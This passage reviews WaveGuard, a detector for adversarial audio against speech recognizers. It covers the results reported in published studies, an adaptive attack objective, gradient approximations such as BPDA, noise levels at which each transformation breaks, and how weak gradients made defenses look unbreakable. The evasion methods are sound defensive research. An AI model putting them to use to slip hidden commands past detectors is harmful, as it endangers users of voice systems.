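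The same study measured an AUC of only 0.67 for WaveGuard on Carlini and Wagner's attack, for which Hussain and colleagues had reported at least 0.99. The choice of target phrases may explain much of the gap. Wu and Rajan used the faulty transcripts from their own attack as targets, and these were probably much closer to the original words than unrelated commands would have been. They also don't say which transformation they used. Their results support the view that WaveGuard detects attacks less reliably when much of the transcript is left intact, but they don't reliably show how large the drop is.

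In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked commercial recognizers by adding fragments of speech sounds to short commands. They did not test WaveGuard, but they applied downsampling, quantization and low-pass filtering to the audio before sending it to four services. After downsampling to 8,000 Hz, the share of attacks that still worked ranged from 63% on Google's service to 92% on Microsoft's. Quantization with steps of 1,024, the same spacing as WaveGuard's 6 bits, affected only IBM's service, where 47% still worked. WaveGuard has no difference to detect when a phrase survives the transformation, because the phrase appears in both transcripts.

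Some attacks survive downsampling better than others. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports an attack that still succeeded for 95% of its target commands after downsampling to 10,000 Hz. Milder downsampling, to 12,000 Hz, cut the success rate of the attack in *ALIF* (2024) to 39%. WaveGuard downsamples to 6,000 Hz, which is harsher than either.

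In the most recent test, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, 2026) computed attacks on an undefended Whisper-small model, then measured the word error rate on English speech with and without WaveGuard's processing.

| Attack | WER without defense | WER with WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean speech) | 4.75% | 6.76% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 15.47% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 7.62% |
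| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 55.36% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.43% | 57.03% |

The processing almost completely undid the effect of Raina and colleagues' muting prefix and removed most of the damage from PGD. It was much less effective against VMI-FGSM, a gradient attack that also samples gradients at nearby points, which makes the perturbation depend less on one exact waveform.

Liao and colleagues developed the feature-vocoder attack themselves. It uses one network to convert speech into features that describe its sounds, alters those features slightly, and uses a second network, a vocoder, to turn them back into audio. The attack therefore changes the speech itself instead of adding noise on top of it, which may be why processing that preserves speech also preserves the attack. On Mandarin recordings, WaveGuard's processing reduced the attack's character error rate only from 72% to 70%.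 Ten volunteers compared original and attacked recordings and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable.

These figures measure whether the processing recovers the right words, but WaveGuard is designed to detect attacks. It can detect an attack even when the processing doesn't recover the right words, if the transcripts before and after processing are wrong in different ways. The error rates set a minimum for how much the two transcripts differ. If one is 99.52% wrong and the other 7.62%, they must differ by at least 92 word edits per 100 words spoken, so WaveGuard's rule would flag nearly every muted recording. For the feature-vocoder attack, the minimum is only 18 edits per 100 words, and the actual difference could be small enough to escape detection or large enough to trigger it. Liao and colleagues report no detection rates and don't say which of the five transformations they used,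 so their results don't show how often WaveGuard would catch this attack.

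## Testing WaveGuard against an attacker who knows it

None of the attacks described so far took WaveGuard into account. A real attacker will learn how the detector works and design audio to evade it, so a high score against unaware attackers is weak evidence of security.

Work on image recognition had already shown that defenses can fail against an attacker who knows them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one leading machine learning conference whose designers had presented them as safe against white-box attacks. They broke six completely and one partially. These seven defenses had mostly made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the model's underlying weakness. One used transformations much like WaveGuard's, such as JPEG compression and rounding pixel values to fewer bits. Its designers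 had reported accuracy above 60% under attack for the strongest versions, and Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0%.

Designers then began to run adaptive attacks, which take the defense into account, but a weak adaptive attack also makes a defense look stronger than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen newer defenses, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks.

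One of the thirteen was a detector for adversarial speech, from *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018). It transcribes part of a recording, such as the first half, and checks whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. Its designers found that four simple transformations, including quantization and downsampling, failed against adaptive attacks but that the detector held up. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because the designers' attack on the detector sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise. An attacker who can add unlimited noise can always succeed, for example by drowning out the original recording.

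Their own attack pushed the full transcript toward the target phrase and the partial transcript toward the beginning of that phrase. It fooled both the recognizer and the detector every time. The median perturbation had a maximum amplitude of 46, compared with 41 when attacking the recognizer alone, so evading the detector as well required only a slightly larger perturbation.

### What the attacker has to achieve

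WaveGuard flags a recording when its transcript changes under the transformation g. To get a command past it, the attacker needs audio that yields the target phrase both before and after g. Hussain and colleagues therefore added a term to Carlini and Wagner's objective. With t now standing for the target phrase, the attacker solves

minimize c · ‖δ‖² + c₁ · CTC-Loss(x + δ, t) + c₂ · CTC-Loss(g(x + δ), t), while keeping every sample of δ within the cap ε.

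The team gave the two CTC terms equal weight and dropped the first term of the loss, relying on the cap to limit the noise. The search ran for 5,000 steps and moved every sample by 10 at each step. Whenever both transcripts matched the target phrase exactly, the search lowered the cap by a fifth and continued.

The attacker doesn't need the two transcripts to match exactly. With mel inversion, WaveGuard's threshold is a CER of 0.33. "Browse to evil dot com" has 22 characters, so the second transcript could contain seven wrong letters, a CER of 0.32, and the recording would still pass. An attack that stopped once the CER fell below the threshold might therefore succeed with less noise than the team's did.

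### Getting a gradient through the transformation

To minimize the third term, the attacker has to know how a small change in the recording affects the loss after g has altered the audio. For some transformations, the gradient doesn't provide this information. Quantization to 6 bits, for example, rounds samples to levels 1,024 apart, so moving a sample by 10 changes the rounded value only about 1% of the time. Otherwise the rounded value stays the same, so the gradient is zero.

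Athalye and colleagues had developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around this. The attacker runs the real transformation when computing the transcript and the loss, but substitutes a smoother function when working backward to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction, since the attack takes many steps.

The simplest substitute is the straight-through estimate, which treats g as if it did nothing. The attacker computes the gradient for the transformed audio and applies it unchanged to the original. This is reasonable for quantization, which keeps each sample close to its original value, but it makes little sense for LPC, which discards part of the signal and rebuilds the waveform from random noise. After LPC, a sample in the output is no longer a slightly altered version of the sample at the same position in the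 input, so the gradient for one is of little use for changing the other.

The other option is to write a differentiable copy of g, so that software can calculate gradients through it. Hussain and colleagues did this for resampling, mel inversion and LPC. For LPC, they also fixed the random seed, so the attacker knew exactly which noise the defense would use. A deployed system could use fresh noise each time, but attackers can respond with the standard method of averaging the gradient over many random draws.

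### The breaking points

The team attacked DeepSpeech on the same 100 recordings as before. They started with a cap of 500 and raised it for the two transformations that withstood the attack. In the table, the amplitude is the mean over the finished perturbations. The two phrase columns give the share of recordings transcribed exactly as the target phrase, before and after the transformation.

| Transformation | Initial cap | Amplitude | Relative loudness | Phrase before | Phrase after | AUC |
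|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | -45.3 dB | 100% | n/a | n/a |
| Shelf filtering | 500 | 92 | -44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantization | 500 | 215 | -36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Down- and upsampling | 500 | 342 | -32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel | 500 | 500 | -29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | -29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel | 1,000 | 1,000 | -23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
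| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | -23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel | 4,000 | 2,461 | -15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | -16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

Filtering, quantization and resampling all failed. Filtering was hardly an obstacle, since the attacker needed an amplitude of 92 instead of 81. Mel inversion and LPC were much harder to beat. At a cap of 500, the attack never got the exact phrase through either of them, and in most recordings the second objective interfered so much that the phrase didn't appear in the first transcript either. Breaking them took at least 25 times the amplitude needed against an undefended recognizer. (For mel inversion, the paper's text gives the breaking point as 2,479 and its table as 2,461, a difference too small to matter.)

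Hussain and colleagues recommend mel inversion over LPC for products used by the public. It caught the largest share of adaptive attacks at very low false-alarm rates, and its AUC fell less than LPC's when the cap doubled to 1,000.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial recording has a higher CER between its two transcripts than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a lower AUC means the detector tends to rank benign recordings as more suspicious than adversarial ones. This can happen because a successful adaptive attack produces the same phrase with and without the transformation, for a CER of zero, while the transformation often removes a letter or two from the transcript of benign speech. With quantization, the detector ranked about 89% of pairs the wrong way round.

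Flagging suspiciously stable recordings wouldn't fix this, because clear benign speech can be just as stable. The transcript of one of the team's benign samples, "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", stayed identical under all five transformations.

### How a poor gradient made LPC look unbreakable

Hussain and colleagues attacked LPC with the straight-through estimate before building the differentiable copy. WaveGuard detected every adversarial recording when the perturbation was capped at 2,000. It still detected every one when they raised the cap to 16,000, at which the perturbation peaked 2 dB above the speech.

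The perfect score came from a failed search for an attack, because no defense of this kind can be that strong. A perturbation 2 dB above the speech implies that the speech typically peaked at about 12,600. With a budget of 16,000, an attacker could cancel the speech completely and still add a quiet recording of someone saying the target phrase, which LPC should preserve as well as it preserves other speech. Even the untransformed audio no longer produced the target phrase reliably. Its transcriptions had a CER of 0.31 to 0.34 against the target, although a perturbation with an amplitude of 81 is enough when there is no defense.

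Athalye and colleagues list two warning signs that fit this case: more noise doesn't help the attacker, and an attack with practically no limit still fails. The San Diego team rightly looked for a better gradient. With the differentiable copy, they broke LPC at an amplitude of 2,167, less than a seventh of the level at which it had seemed perfect.

The final figures for mel inversion and LPC are likewise upper limits on the noise an attacker needs. A successful attack shows that a certain amount of noise is enough, but not that less would fail, so a better optimizer or a looser objective could lower these figures. The differentiable attacks did succeed steadily more often as the noise cap rose, as they should, which gives the figures some support.

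Prescott and colleagues found the same kind of overestimate with neural audio codecs. These codecs encode each piece of sound as the nearest entry in a learned list, then the nearest entry for what remains, and so on. Choosing an entry, like rounding, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. When changes to the audio were capped at half a percent of the speech's peak, an attack using the straight-through estimate gave a small Whisper model a word error rate of about 7% behind any of three codecs. Without a codec, an ordinary PGD attack with the same cap raised the error rate to 77%.

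The attack had made little progress on its own objective, so its poor results were weak evidence that the codecs had almost solved the problem. Prescott and colleagues then replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all entries, in which nearer ones count for more, and gradually sharpened it toward a single choice. This attack did substantially more damage, especially at the stronger compression settings. They measured transcription errors from untargeted attacks, so their figures don't directly measure WaveGuard's detection rates. They also didn't tune the sharpening for each codec, so even stronger attacks may be possible.

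### Is speech harder to attack than images?

Hussain and colleagues argue that the lessons from image classifiers don't fully apply to speech recognition. An adaptive attack on an image classifier has to preserve only one label through the transformation, whereas an attack on a speech recognizer has to produce a whole sequence of symbols correctly both before and after the transformation.

This may be part of the reason mel inversion and LPC did well, but it can't be the main one. The attacker also had to get the sequence right twice against the shelf filter and the temporal-dependency detector, and that made the attack barely any harder. Mel inversion and LPC differ from those defenses in how much of the waveform they discard and rebuild.

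The team also offers a transfer test as evidence that audio differs from images. They computed perturbations against undefended DeepSpeech, then raised their amplitude to between 1,000 and 8,000. Mel inversion and LPC still gave an AUC of 0.99 at every level, even with the perturbation only 5 dB below the speech. An attacker who doesn't know about WaveGuard therefore can't beat it by making the perturbation louder. But we can infer little from this about an attacker who suspects such a defense and includes a copy of it when computing the attack.

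Speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, is a useful comparison because it works on audio but gives one answer per recording, like an image classifier. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 22 transformations and found that most, including quantization, became ineffective under adaptive attack. Quantization also failed in WaveGuard.

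Speech compression at a constant bit rate withstood white-box attacks that used the straight-through estimate. Chen and colleagues found that this compression changes the waveform much more than variable-rate compression, partly by shifting it in time, so treating it as if it did nothing, as the estimate does, is a poor approximation. They left better approximations to future work, and after what happened with LPC, it would be unwise to consider constant-rate compression robust until someone has tried them.

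Their most robust defense combined a randomized transformation of the audio features with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples. With this defense, the model correctly identified 61% of speakers under the strongest version of their PGD attack, compared with 47% with adversarial training alone. The attack also needed 27,500 passes through the model per recording instead of 100. WaveGuard avoids the work of retraining the model, but it also lacks this kind of protection.

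### What "robust" means when the attack is audible

The WaveGuard paper's abstract calls the defense "robust against an adaptive adversary even in a complete whitebox setting". The table contradicts this claim if it is taken literally, since an attacker with full knowledge broke all five transformations. Hussain and colleagues argue that the noise needed to break mel inversion and LPC is plainly audible, while the attack is supposed to go unnoticed. The peak of that noise is between a seventh and a fifth of the speech's peak.

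The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone is listening. A person sitting next to a voice assistant may well notice the noise. It may go unnoticed in an audio file that a server transcribes automatically, or in a room where a television is on. Even someone who hears hiss won't necessarily hear the hidden command, and may assume the recording is bad.

The team also didn't measure audibility. They describe an amplitude of 500, at -29.4 dB, as "fairly perceptible", but the "quasi-imperceptible" perturbations of the 2019 paper were almost as loud at their highest setting. Only a listening test could settle which description is more accurate. Amplitude can also overstate audibility, because resynthesized speech, as in Liao and colleagues' feature-vocoder attack, can differ greatly from the original waveform and still sound the same to most people.

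The evidence is also limited to 100 short clips and one recognizer. All the adaptive attacks were targeted, even though WaveGuard had done worst against the untargeted universal perturbation. An informed attacker who only wants to disrupt a transcript needs two similar wrong transcripts, and neither has to contain a particular phrase. Silence might be an easy target, given how little noise Carlini and Wagner needed to erase speech, but Hussain and colleagues did not try it.

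A second defense at the same 2021 conference did include a listening test. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) assumed that adversarial examples are unavoidable and tried to make them audible. They removed sounds that people can't hear, along with frequencies outside 200 to 7,000 Hz, and retrained Kaldi, an open-source recognizer, on what was left. An attacker then has to put the perturbation in sounds that people can hear. A stricter setting also removes some faint but audible sound.

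Their attacker knew everything about the system and had no limit on the noise. The attack succeeded on all 50 test recordings against ordinary Kaldi, on 2 with the filter raised 12 dB above the threshold of hearing, and on none at 14 dB. The filter also increased the word error rate on normal speech, from 5.55% with the frequency limits alone to 7.37% at 12 dB and 7.83% at 14 dB.

These results need the same caution as WaveGuard's. An unlimited attacker failed on all 50 recordings, which is the warning sign that Tramèr and colleagues described. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that such an attacker could replace the recording with the spoken command, and they accept that other recordings or new attack methods might succeed. Their headline figure, that the defense forces an attacker to add an average of 24.33 dB more noise, comes from the 12 dB setting, so it is based on only two successful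 attacks.

The listening test is stronger evidence. The researchers recruited 355 people online and asked them to rate the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong clips from 0 to 100. The attacked clips included the least noisy examples that had beaten the 12 dB version of Dompteur, along with attacks on weaker versions and on ordinary Kaldi. Listeners could clearly tell the attacks on Dompteur from the clean originals, and rated them as noisier than the attacks on ordinary Kaldi. But they had the clean original for comparison, which a victim would not have, so the test shows that people can hear the noise but not whether they would suspect an attack.
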